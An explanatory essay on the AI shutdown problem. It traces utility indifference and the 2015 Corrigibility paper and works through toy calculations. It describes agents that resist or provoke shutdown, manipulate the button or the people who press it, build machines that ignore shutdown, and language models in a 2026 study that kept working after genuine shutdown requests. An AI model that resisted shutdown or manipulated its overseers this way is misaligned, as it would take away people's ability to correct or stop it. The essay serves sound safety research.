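# Did causal influence diagrams improve on utility indifference and safe interruptibility?

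## The shutdown problem, and the difference between conditioning and intervening

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, proposed formal approaches between 2010 and 2016, as did Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher who worked with Armstrong. Their main tool was utility indifference, a family of methods that adjust an agent's utility so that the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a chosen event, such as the press of an off-button. Orseau and Armstrong extended the idea to learning agents as safe interruptibility, which means that interrupting an agent does not teach it to avoid or seek interruption.

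Researchers began restating these proposals in terms of causal models in 2016, and as causal influence diagrams in 2019. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Whether the restatement repaired the methods or only changed their notation depends largely on the difference between conditioning on a variable, which means learning its value, and intervening on it, which means setting its value from outside.

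### Why an agent would resist its off-switch

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, considers an agent whose goal is to produce paperclips. The agent will produce fewer paperclips after a shutdown, so any action that makes shutdown less likely gains expected utility, even though survival is not part of the goal. Adding a shutdown routine does not help if the agent can edit its own code, because deleting the routine raises the expected number of paperclips.

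An obvious repair is to give the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that uninterrupted work is worth 10, that there is a 50% chance of a press, and that the agent can change this chance by doing its work slightly worse, so that the work is worth 9 instead of 10.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
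|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Obstruct the button | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent does best by obstructing the button when *c* is below 7.75 and by provoking a press when *c* is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone only between those values, and the range narrows as manipulation loses the agent less utility. If manipulation loses it none, every value except exactly 10 gives the agent a reason to interfere. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved both results in general in *Corrigibility*, the MIRI paper that gave the problem its standard form. Provocation is the nastier of the two, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

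Even a well-chosen constant reward for stopping goes out of date. If the agent wins a lottery, carrying on becomes worth more than that reward, and the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown. The reward would have to change with the value of carrying on, and utility indifference is an attempt to make it do so.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result that applies beyond this toy case, which Thorstad (2026) restates and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's agent can leave a button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably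 causes a press if it prefers what it expects after one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts a separate argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to avoid states that lead only to themselves, such as shutdown, because these states close off every other future.

Thorstad objects to the assumption about tampering. People who ask an agent to shut down probably believe that something bad will happen otherwise, and an agent that takes this into account may come to favour stopping. An agent that cares about human preferences will also not be indifferent between honouring the request and defying it. These points weaken the inference from the theorem to catastrophe, which is Thorstad's target. They matter less for the design problem, since Soares and colleagues explicitly treat the agent's ordinary utility function as a flawed first attempt. Designers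 who could count on the agent to respect human preferences would need a shutdown button much less.

Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent must not cause the instruction, arguing that an agent about to do great damage may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Most formulations keep this requirement, including the one in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Without it, as the table shows, a designer could eliminate resistance simply by setting the reward too high.

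Something like this problem occurs in current systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven language models 63,000 times. Together, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%. Some carried on after checking the request's signature and finding it genuine. They gave mixed reasons, including suspicion of the request and unfinished work, so the results show that non-compliance occurs but not that expected-utility reasoning causes it.

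### Observing a variable and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency that she cannot notice. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and give her migraines, but the bananas have no effect on the migraines. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1.

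Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eat a banana. Cheryl eats one on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days, and she has the deficiency on about 69% of those days. Given this observation, the probability of a migraine is therefore about 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 0.65, compared with 0.12 on a day without a banana.

Now suppose the colleague makes her eat a banana regardless of her condition. The chance that she has the deficiency stays at 20%, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 if the colleague takes all the bananas away. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

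P(migraine | banana) ≈ 0.65, but P(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.26.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine is worth −20. If she evaluates her options by conditioning, eating scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she abstains. If she evaluates them by intervening, eating scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she eats. When she abstains, she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, and her chance of a migraine does not change. Philosophers call the two methods evidential and causal decision theory. According to Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, the two camps disagree over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about.

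A short calculation shows when the difference disappears. Let W stand for everything settled before X that might also bear on the outcome Y, whether or not anyone has measured it. Then

P(y | X=x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(w | x)

P(y | do(X=x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(w)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Observing X changes the probabilities of the circumstances behind it, but setting X does not. If X is random and independent of everything before it, P(w | x) equals P(w) and the formulas give the same answer. If Cheryl had let a coin decide whether she ate the banana, we would learn nothing about her potassium from seeing her eat it, and both probabilities would be 0.26. Randomised drug trials rely on the same fact. At the other extreme, *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a model in which a common cause with probability p fully determines both X and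 Y. In that model, observing X=1 makes Y=1 certain, but setting X=1 leaves the probability of Y=1 at p.

The graphical version of the rule is more general. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) allows an observation of X to replace an intervention on X if X and Y are independent once every arrow leaving X is deleted. A purely random X has no incoming arrows, so after the deletion nothing connects it to Y and the condition holds. It can also hold for some non-random variables if one also conditions on the right other variables.

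For the shutdown problem, W includes the agent's own earlier actions. A person who watches the agent and then decides whether to press a button is reacting to those actions and to other past events, so the press is far from independent of what came before. Armstrong's original proposal used a random event that the agent could not influence and that was independent of what came before. MIRI replaced that event with a button.

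### Structural causal models and causal influence diagrams

A structural causal model defines precisely what it means to set a variable. In Pearl's definition it has four parts: background variables that represent influences from outside the model, the variables of interest, a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and changes nothing else. This removes every arrow into X from the graph. In Cheryl's case, it removes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana but leaves the arrow from the deficiency to the migraine. Setting X can therefore change only X and the variables it affects. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes the same operation as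 surgery on the graph, and in the altered model conditioning on X is equivalent to intervening on X.

A model of this kind does not yet represent choices. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) adapted influence diagrams, an older tool of decision analysis, by requiring every arrow to represent a causal relationship. Rectangles mark decisions, octagons mark utilities, and circles mark chance nodes, which cover everything else. A dotted arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides. In one example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot measure, so the dotted arrow comes from a step counter instead.

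Everitt and colleagues separate the graph from the model. The graph shows only which variables can influence which. The model adds a probability distribution for every node except the decisions, whose distributions are unspecified until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it knows. A theorem about the graph alone therefore holds for every model with that graph, whatever its probabilities. Researchers still use the formalism outside work on shutdown, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

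Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, combine the two constructions. Their models have a function for every variable except the decisions, and once a policy fills those in, the result is an ordinary structural causal model in which do() has its usual meaning. They define a shutdown problem as any such model, with one agent and two decisions, that contains this chain:

**D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U**

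D₁ is the agent's first decision. H is the human's request, either to shut down (H=0) or to carry on (H=1). D₂ is the agent's second decision, made after the request. S records whether the agent and any other agents it has created have shut down, and U is the human's utility. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. At D₁ it shapes the conversation, perhaps so that the user will not want to leave. The user then asks it to stop or lets it go on, and at D₂ it complies or opens a new chat window.

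The diagram may also have further arrows. Because D₂ and S are separate variables, it can represent an agent that obeys at D₂ but has already, at D₁, built helpers that will not stop. The user's underlying opinion of the chatbot, a variable L, influences both the request H and the utility U, much as potassium influences both bananas and migraines.

Conditioning on H=1 leaves the arrows into H in place, so H=1 is evidence about its causes. A user who lets the chatbot continue probably enjoys it, or else the chatbot has manipulated them. The first decision can therefore change the result by changing which circumstances are likely given H=1. The intervention do(H=1) removes the arrows from D₁ and L into H. The user's opinion then keeps its original probabilities, and the agent's choice at D₁ cannot affect H. D₁ may still affect U by other routes, such as the quality of the conversation.

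### Telling a translation from an advance

Suppose a later paper writes do(H=1) where an earlier one conditioned on H=1. The change is an advance if the new version gives the right answer in some case where the old one gave the wrong answer. Even if both versions always recommend the same actions, the change can be an advance if it lets people prove or detect something the old version did not. An example would be a method for finding an incentive from the graph alone, without numerical values. If neither is true and the old failures remain, the later paper only restates the earlier one in new notation.

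If a coin decides what Cheryl eats, replacing "given banana" with do(banana) changes the notation but none of the numbers, whereas if the deficiency drives what she eats, the same substitution reverses the advice. Similarly, a causal rewriting could merely translate Armstrong's random-event proposal and still be a real advance on MIRI's button, so each earlier proposal needs its own comparison.

The best test cases are failures published before the causal version appeared, since authors can always construct an example that suits their own method. Soares and colleagues describe two. Their agent has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds also obey the button, and it can gain by arranging for bad luck and a button press to coincide. They suggested that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix the second failure, and thought the first would be harder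 to fix. A causal method that fixes the second passes the test, although Soares and colleagues deserve part of the credit for suggesting the idea in 2015.

Carey and Everitt write that earlier work lacked a general framework for the problem and a formal definition of corrigibility, the wider property of cooperating with correction. A framework and definition are an advance to the extent that they allow proofs or comparisons that nobody could make before. If a new version fixes one case but fails in another that its predecessor handled, its value depends on which case matters more in practice.

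## 2010 to 2015: Armstrong makes an agent indifferent to a random event

Armstrong introduced utility indifference in a 2010 forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, and refined it in a short technical report the same year, *Utility indifference*. His original version, random-event indifference, starts from a crude safeguard in which a person watches an AI, ready to detonate explosives and destroy it if it turns on humanity. An AI that knows about the explosives will plan around them, for instance by seizing the detonator first.

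In the forum post, the AI can cooperate, defect after taking control of the observer, or defect and leave the observer alone. Controlling the observer complicates the plan and raises its chance of failing from 1% to 2%. If the observer presses the button, the explosives go off if a random event X is 1, which has probability *p*. Otherwise X is 0 and nothing happens. Armstrong gives no utilities, but suppose that a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 50, and failure or destruction 0, and that *p* is 99.9%.

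| Plan | Expected utility | Expected utility if an explosion counts as a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Defect and control the observer | 98 | 98 |
| Defect and leave the observer alone | 0.1 | 99 |

The original AI gains control of the observer and then takes over. The adjusted AI takes over without controlling the observer first, and the explosives destroy it about 98.9% of the time. The adjustment also removes any deterrent. If nobody could control the observer, the original AI would cooperate because defecting would be worth almost nothing, but the adjusted AI would still defect.

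Designers would have to know how much the AI values a takeover to fill in the last column by hand. Armstrong remarks that designers who knew this would simply make the AI place no value on takeovers. He wanted a correction that works for any utility function, including one that nobody understands.

### The corrected utility

Armstrong's report sorts possible worlds into groups. Each group E contains all the worlds that share the same history up to X. Within it, E1 is the set of worlds where X=1 and E0 the set where X=0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the expected utilities of the two sets, each calculated as if the agent were certain to end up there. If *u* is the agent's original utility function, the corrected one is:

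v = u, where X=0 or X never takes place

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0), where X=1

For example, a paperclip-making agent has just built a factory. If X=0, the factory will make either 120 or 80 paperclips with equal probability, so U(E0) is 100. If X=1, the explosives go off and the ruins yield either 10 or 0, so U(E1) is 5. The correction adds 95 to the utility of each world with an explosion, raising them to 105 and 95. Both sets of worlds now average 100, so the expected utility of this history is 100*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 for every *p*. The correction shifts both explosion worlds by the same amount, so their utilities still differ by 10.

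The proof that the agent's earlier choices do not depend on *p* needs one more step, because the agent keeps learning until X happens. Two worlds in the same group look identical up to that point. New information can therefore rule out a whole group, but it can never rule out E1 and leave E0, or the reverse. Every group that survives is still balanced. Leaving aside worlds where X never takes place, the expected corrected utility of a plan is

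Σ_E P(E | plan) · U(E0)

and *p* does not appear in it.

Armstrong's first attempt did not group worlds by history. It balanced all the X=1 worlds against all the X=0 worlds at once, and the forum post reports a counterexample found by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds: two with X=0, worth 2 and 0, and two with X=1, both worth 0. A single correction adds 1 to each X=1 world, so both sides average 1. If the agent then learns something before X that rules out the second world on each side, X=0 is worth 2 and X=1 is worth 1, so the agent has a reason to interfere. Grouping by history prevents this. Because the information arrives before X, the first world on each side belongs to one group and the second to another, and the two X=1 worlds get the values 2 and 0.

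Armstrong also considered an AI that rewrites itself. Applying the correction a second time changes nothing, so he expected an AI with a corrected utility function to replace that function only with another corrected one. He conceded that this isn't guaranteed, because another agent might threaten AIs that have the correction, or the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

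### A quantum event, and a signal on a wire

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X over an ordinary coin toss or an event whose outcome the AI merely does not know. He wanted *p* to stay constant, whereas a probability that reflects ignorance changes as the AI learns more. He also wanted to avoid dividing zero by zero in the correction. U(E0) is a total divided by the probability of E0, which is zero if the AI works out in advance that X will certainly be 1. He thought a coin toss might do in a sufficiently chaotic environment.

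This is also why pressing the button does not always set off the explosives. It is easy to write an instruction to treat X=1 like X=0, as long as both can happen, but hard to write one to act as if there were no explosives, because that does not specify which explosion-free world should replace each world with an explosion.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gave the idea a more practical form. Pressing an off-button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers define only this event for the AI and correct its utility so that a shutdown is worth as much as a blocked signal. Armstrong objected to others' suggestion of making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, because pressing a button is hard to define and false beliefs in a very capable AI could have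 unpredictable effects.

Giving blocked signals the value of successful ones instead would also make the AI indifferent, but it would then behave as if every shutdown worked. Armstrong proposed a similar method for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its answers pass through a channel that has a tiny chance of erasing them, and the correction makes an answer that people read worth the same to the oracle as an erased one. The oracle then gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate readers.

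### From shutdown to a change of values

The 2015 paper is mainly about agents that learn their values from people. In another forum post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong writes that such an agent needs interim values and must be willing to revise them, which is difficult because values that change too easily hardly count as values.

Armstrong illustrates the danger with an agent that gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks its programmers, they will tell it that cakes are right. The agent does not ask, because three deaths at half weight give an expected utility of 1.5, while asking leads to one cake at full weight, which gives only 1. Ideally, Armstrong would have required that no action could change the expected probability that a given utility function is right, whatever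 further facts one takes as given. He did not know how to build an agent that met this requirement, so he adapted indifference instead.

Suppose the agent has utility function *u* and a signal instructs it to adopt *v*, which now stands for the new utility function and not for the corrected one of 2010. The signal again passes a random event that almost always lets it through. Write u→v for a change that succeeds and u→u for one that the random event blocks permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility changes as follows:

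u → v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

If the agent expects 30 from *v* after the change and would have expected 100 from *u* without it, its new utility is *v* − 30 + 100. This averages 100, so the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. By Armstrong's theorem, the agent maximises *u* alone before the change and *v* alone after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The formula works only if the utility the agent can obtain is bounded.

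His supporting results show that an agent has no preference between *v* and some third function *w* as its next utility function if it can choose either without losing utility. It also gains nothing by preparing for *v*, because if preparation would raise the expected 30 to 50, the amount subtracted also rises to 50. An agent that can add 3 to *u* now or 5 later will wait, even if it knows that its values will change in the meantime and that it will therefore never act.

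### Why the first version was already causal

Armstrong's quantum event, like the coin in Cheryl's case, is random and independent of everything before it, so comparing worlds where the wire happened to block the signal gives the same numbers as comparing worlds where someone set the wire to block it. In Pearl's notation, an agent with the corrected utility picks the plan with the highest E[u | do(X=0)]. Armstrong did not use this notation, and in the 2015 paper he declined to define counterfactuals because he said an intuitive understanding was enough.

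If the causal reading relied on independence alone, it would not apply to the 2010 report's general definition, which allows X to be any probabilistic event. One of the report's examples is the future value of the stock market, which depends on what came before. The report introduces independence only later, in its advice about quantum measurements and in the proof of a lemma.

Grouping by history fills most of this gap. Armstrong's sum over groups has the same structure as the intervention formula, with histories in place of the circumstances W. U(E0) is the expected utility given a particular history and X=0, and the sum weights it by the probability of that history, without conditioning on X. The corrected utility therefore amounts to an intervention even when X has causes, as long as each group fixes everything before X that also affects the outcome.

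A stock-market example shows what happens when the groups are too coarse. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the agent's business is worth 10 in a boom and 0 in a slump. The market falls (X=0) with probability 0.1 in a boom and 0.9 in a slump, and the fall itself does not affect the business.

| How the value given X=0 is calculated | Value of the business |
|---|---|
| Boom and slump in one group | 1 |
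| Boom and slump in separate groups | 5 |
| Intervention, do(X=0) | 5 |

With a single group, a fall in the market is evidence of a slump, and the agent would give up the business for a guaranteed 3. The answer is 5 with separate groups, as it is with the intervention. It would also be 5 with a single group if the market moved at random. More generally, according to the report's lemma, merging histories does no harm if X is independent of the past. Armstrong valued the lemma because people could not list every history and would have to start with rough groups.

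How finely worlds are grouped depends on what "history" means. In the forum post, Armstrong groups worlds together if no observation the AI can make before X would distinguish them, but adds that ideally they would be indistinguishable even in theory. A commenter described how an agent could exploit the looser definition. It could shut its eyes, have an assistant play the lottery, and tell the assistant to try to kill it if the ticket lost. Since the agent observes nothing, wins and losses fall into one group. In nearly all the worlds in that group where the agent survives, the ticket won, so the plan seems to be worth as much as winning.

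Armstrong replied that the assistant could only trigger the detonator. X would still be random, and by then the ticket would have lost whether X was 1 or 0. The commenter accepted this. The randomness of X therefore protected the scheme where the grouping was too coarse. The reply also depends on the agent being unable to influence X. Armstrong acknowledged this by making an exception for anyone who could manipulate quantum probabilities.

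The 2015 paper's treatment is causal in some places and careless in others. Its simplest method gives each world where the signal gets through the utility of a world that differs only in X. If everything after X stays the same, then in the second world the wire blocks the signal but the AI shuts down anyway, which makes the comparison useless. But Armstrong describes worlds by their "underlying" physical variables, and if these determine the later variables, changing X also changes its consequences, as do() would.

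Armstrong's summary of the agent's behaviour is harder to defend. In it, the agent maximises the expected value of *u* given u→u, meaning that someone sent the signal and the wire blocked it. Only the blocking is random, so an agent following the summary literally could arrange for people to send the signal only if its lottery ticket had won. Given u→u, the ticket would then be certain to have won. The update rule offers no such advantage if the agent calculates the rule's terms when the signal arrives, because if the ticket loses, people send no signal and the agent gets no compensation.

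Random-event indifference was therefore causal in substance from 2010, but it sets only the event on the wire. The human's decision to press the button still has all its usual causes, including the agent's behaviour.

### The costs

An agent with the corrected utility behaves as if the wire always blocked the signal. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that giving X=1 a prior probability of zero would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong agreed but preferred to change the utility function, partly because an AI with the altered prior would later find that an event it had considered impossible had happened.

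The agent can make bad bets even when its beliefs are correct. Suppose it expects someone to press the button tomorrow, and it can make a bet that wins 1 if the wire blocks the signal and loses 100 if the signal gets through. If signals get through 99.9% of the time, the bet loses about 99.9 on average. But the loss lowers U(E1), and the correction adds the same amount back, so the agent counts the bet as a sure gain of 1. Soares and colleagues also mention bad gambles as a defect of Armstrong's version.

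Indifference to the signal gives the agent no reason to protect the button either. Armstrong noted that the agent might dismantle the whole apparatus if it needed the raw materials, so designers would have to add other protections. An agent that expects its values to change will also give up anything it would value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong considered this an unavoidable, though perhaps undesirable, result of indifference.

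The same cancellation affects any machines the agent builds. If they would keep operating after a shutdown, the harm occurs in worlds where the shutdown signal gets through, and the correction removes that harm from the agent's calculation. The agent will therefore not accept even a small loss to make them obey. Soares and colleagues credit Armstrong's version with avoiding this failure, but his formulas do not support that claim, and a footnote in his 2015 paper lists helpers without the updating mechanism among the problems still to solve. Arbital makes a similar objection to the 2010 report, although it attributes a different formula to Armstrong, based on the best results attainable under separate normal and shutdown utility functions. The report uses only one utility function and takes averages over shared histories.

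Intervening on the wire and leaving the button alone has another drawback. The agent values a successful shutdown as much as a failed one, but a failed shutdown can still be worse for it than no attempt. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017), Armstrong describes the world after a failed attempt as odd, with people panicking and trying again to shut the AI down. If the agent assigns that world 5 fewer units of utility than one in which nobody pressed the button, it will sacrifice up to 5 units to prevent the press. Armstrong wrote that he would rather make the agent indifferent to the human decision itself, but that the obvious way to do this brings back the lottery trick.

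## 2015: the corrigibility paper replaces the random event with a button

Armstrong's method makes an agent indifferent to an event on a wire. The designer of an off-button also wants the agent not to interfere with the button or the people who decide whether to press it. *Corrigibility* therefore applied indifference to the button press itself. Armstrong wrote the paper with three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a workshop in January 2015. MIRI announced it the previous October in *New paper* (2014), which acknowledged that no proposal had been shown to meet all the paper's requirements.

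### Three steps and five requirements

Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and stays correctable as it rewrites itself and builds other systems. They used the shutdown button as a small test case for corrigibility and did not expect anyone to put one on a real machine.

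*Corrigibility* rejects two shortcuts. One is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to its programmers. In the paper's example, an agent that maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging anyone. The other shortcut is to penalise behaviour such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent would then search for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. *Corrigibility* argues that it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

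In the paper's model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and then takes a second action a₂. The observation shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and may also show other things. The probability of each observation, p(o; a₁), can depend on a₁, so the agent's first action can change the chance of a press. The programmers appear in the model only through these probabilities.

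The designers have two utility functions. U_N describes normal work and may contain mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to cause a press.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
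5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Researchers still judge new methods by this list. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) meets every item except the one about subagents, for which it needs an extension. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem, which Thorstad adapts, has no separate requirement about subagents.

### The correction term

If the value of a shutdown depends only on the agent's last action, the designers can set the reward for stopping equal to the most that U_N could yield without a press. That is too simple for an agent that might build machines at the first step, because a shutdown is worth less if the machines keep running. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on a₁ as well, and add a correction that also depends on a₁:

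U = U_N, if there is no press

U = U_S + f(a₁), if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If normal work is worth 100 and a shutdown 20, f is 80, and the agent expects 100 whether it carries on or shuts down.

The term f is the same for every a₂, so adding it does not change which a₂ is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the expected values in f depend on a₂ and the agent chooses a₂ using U, which contains f. After a press, the agent picks the a₂ with the highest U_S, which meets the requirement to shut down. An agent that makes a longer series of choices needs a separate correction for every partial history.

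The consequence for the first action takes three lines:

E[U | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

so E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

Both cases have the same expected utility, so the probability of a press does not affect the agent's choices. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will. It will not accept even a tiny loss of U_N just to make a press more or less likely, so it will not obstruct or provoke a press as a fixed reward would encourage it to do.

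### Why conditioning on a button is different

Armstrong's agent also behaves as if one outcome were impossible, but the random event on the wire is independent of everything the agent does. In the corrigibility paper, the agent can influence the button press, which can depend on a₁ and on anything that happens after a₁.

Writing out the conditional expectation shows why this matters:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_N × 1(no press); a₁] / P(no press; a₁)

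Here 1(no press) equals 1 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. The agent can raise the result without improving any outcome, by arranging for the button to be pressed when the outcome would be bad, which excludes that outcome from the calculation. Excluding outcomes worth 0, for example, shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event unriggable if its expected probability does not depend on the agent's policy. It gives a version of this formula for an agent that acts as if an event could never happen, but only for unriggable events, so the denominator is the same for every policy.

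*Forum Digest* (2015), a guide to posts on a research forum, describes the corrigibility paper as using causal counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. That fits the formula's treatment of the agent's action, if the semicolon in p(o; a₁) means that the action is set from outside. But the vertical bar before "no press" is ordinary conditioning, so the formula treats the button evidentially rather than causally.

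### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. In this example, nobody else will press the button.

| First action | E[U_N × 1(no press)] | P(no press) | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
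| Watch the coin | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The arm does not affect the coin, but if the arm exists, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The correction then gives the agent 10 for shutting down after tails, because the agent expects 10 when the button is not pressed. If the agent instead evaluated its options by setting the button to unpressed, the chance of heads would stay at 50%.

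This is compatible with the result that the agent will not sacrifice utility to change the chance of a press, because it can still strongly prefer that presses coincide with some outcomes rather than others. Suppose steady work is worth 100, and a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1,000. An agent that can build an arm to press the button if the ticket loses will value the ticket at the full 1,000, so it will give up its work and almost certainly shut itself down.

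The agent can also have a reason to prevent presses as well as to cause them. Suppose somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on heads. An unpressed button then means tails, so the toss is worth nothing to the agent. Removing the arm raises the value to 5.

People can serve the same purpose as the arm. If the programmers tend to press the button after events that U_N rates very highly, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its own button can commit itself to doing damage after every setback, so that people press the button then. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI's later account of this research, describes an agent that terrifies its user whenever something goes wrong. According to that account, MIRI put the problem to mathematicians at several workshops, and none of them found a really good solution.

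Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis criticised in 1981 as an irrational policy of "managing the news". Cheryl makes the same mistake when she refuses a harmless banana because eating it would be bad news about her potassium. They therefore suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave this to future work.

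Grouping worlds by history, as Armstrong does, would not fix the button version. If heads and tails count as separate histories and the arm never fails, there is no world in which the coin lands tails and the button stays unpressed. The correction for tails then requires dividing zero by zero, which Armstrong had wanted a quantum event to prevent. If the arm occasionally fails, such worlds exist, they are worth 0, and the arm's value falls back to 5. It must be possible in every history for the button to be pressed or unpressed, and a button that the agent can control does not guarantee that.

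### Machines that do not stop

The other failure can happen without any trickery. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. Software that safely stops the machines after a button press takes slightly longer to write. Suppose the extra work lowers U_N by 1, and U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

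| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Corrected value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, even if somebody will almost certainly press it. Soares and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose one first action scores ε higher on U_N without a press, and another scores δ higher on U_S after a press. The agent takes the action with the higher U_N, however small ε is and however large δ is. An agent that can rewrite its own code will therefore drop its shutdown behaviour if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient.

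Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in the correction and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Whatever makes shutdown worse also reduces the amount the correction subtracts, so the agent loses nothing overall. If a designer stopped the agent from anticipating this offsetting change, the agent would disapprove of its future selves for using a different correction and would have a reason to interfere with them.

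Soares and colleagues called this failure "trickier" to fix than managing the news, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. The failure also follows from their requirement that the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button, since a true U_N-maximiser would take the extra unit. A method that gets the machines to stop must therefore give up some U_N beforehand, and they do not settle how much. Preserving shutdown "at all costs" would be no better, since the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

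The two failures have separate causes. Arbital discusses a different formula, which has no correction term and gives fixed weights to the two cases:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

With the numbers in the table, machines that ignore the button score 75 − 250 = −175 and machines that obey it score 74.25, so the agent makes them obey. But the formula still conditions on the button. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent will take control of the button and commit itself to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. An unpressed button then means that the asteroid missed. The conditioning causes the agent to manage the news in this way, so replacing it with an intervention should fix the problem. But the agent will still neglect the machines if the compensation stays, because the compensation causes that neglect.

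### The credit given to Armstrong's version

Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids the failure with the machinery, citing his companion paper for the same workshop. But Armstrong concedes the problem in a footnote, where he lists it among the issues that the corrigibility paper raises. He thought a small tweak might solve it but did not supply one. The corrigibility paper thus refers readers to Armstrong's paper for the solution, and his paper refers them back for the problem, although he was an author of both.

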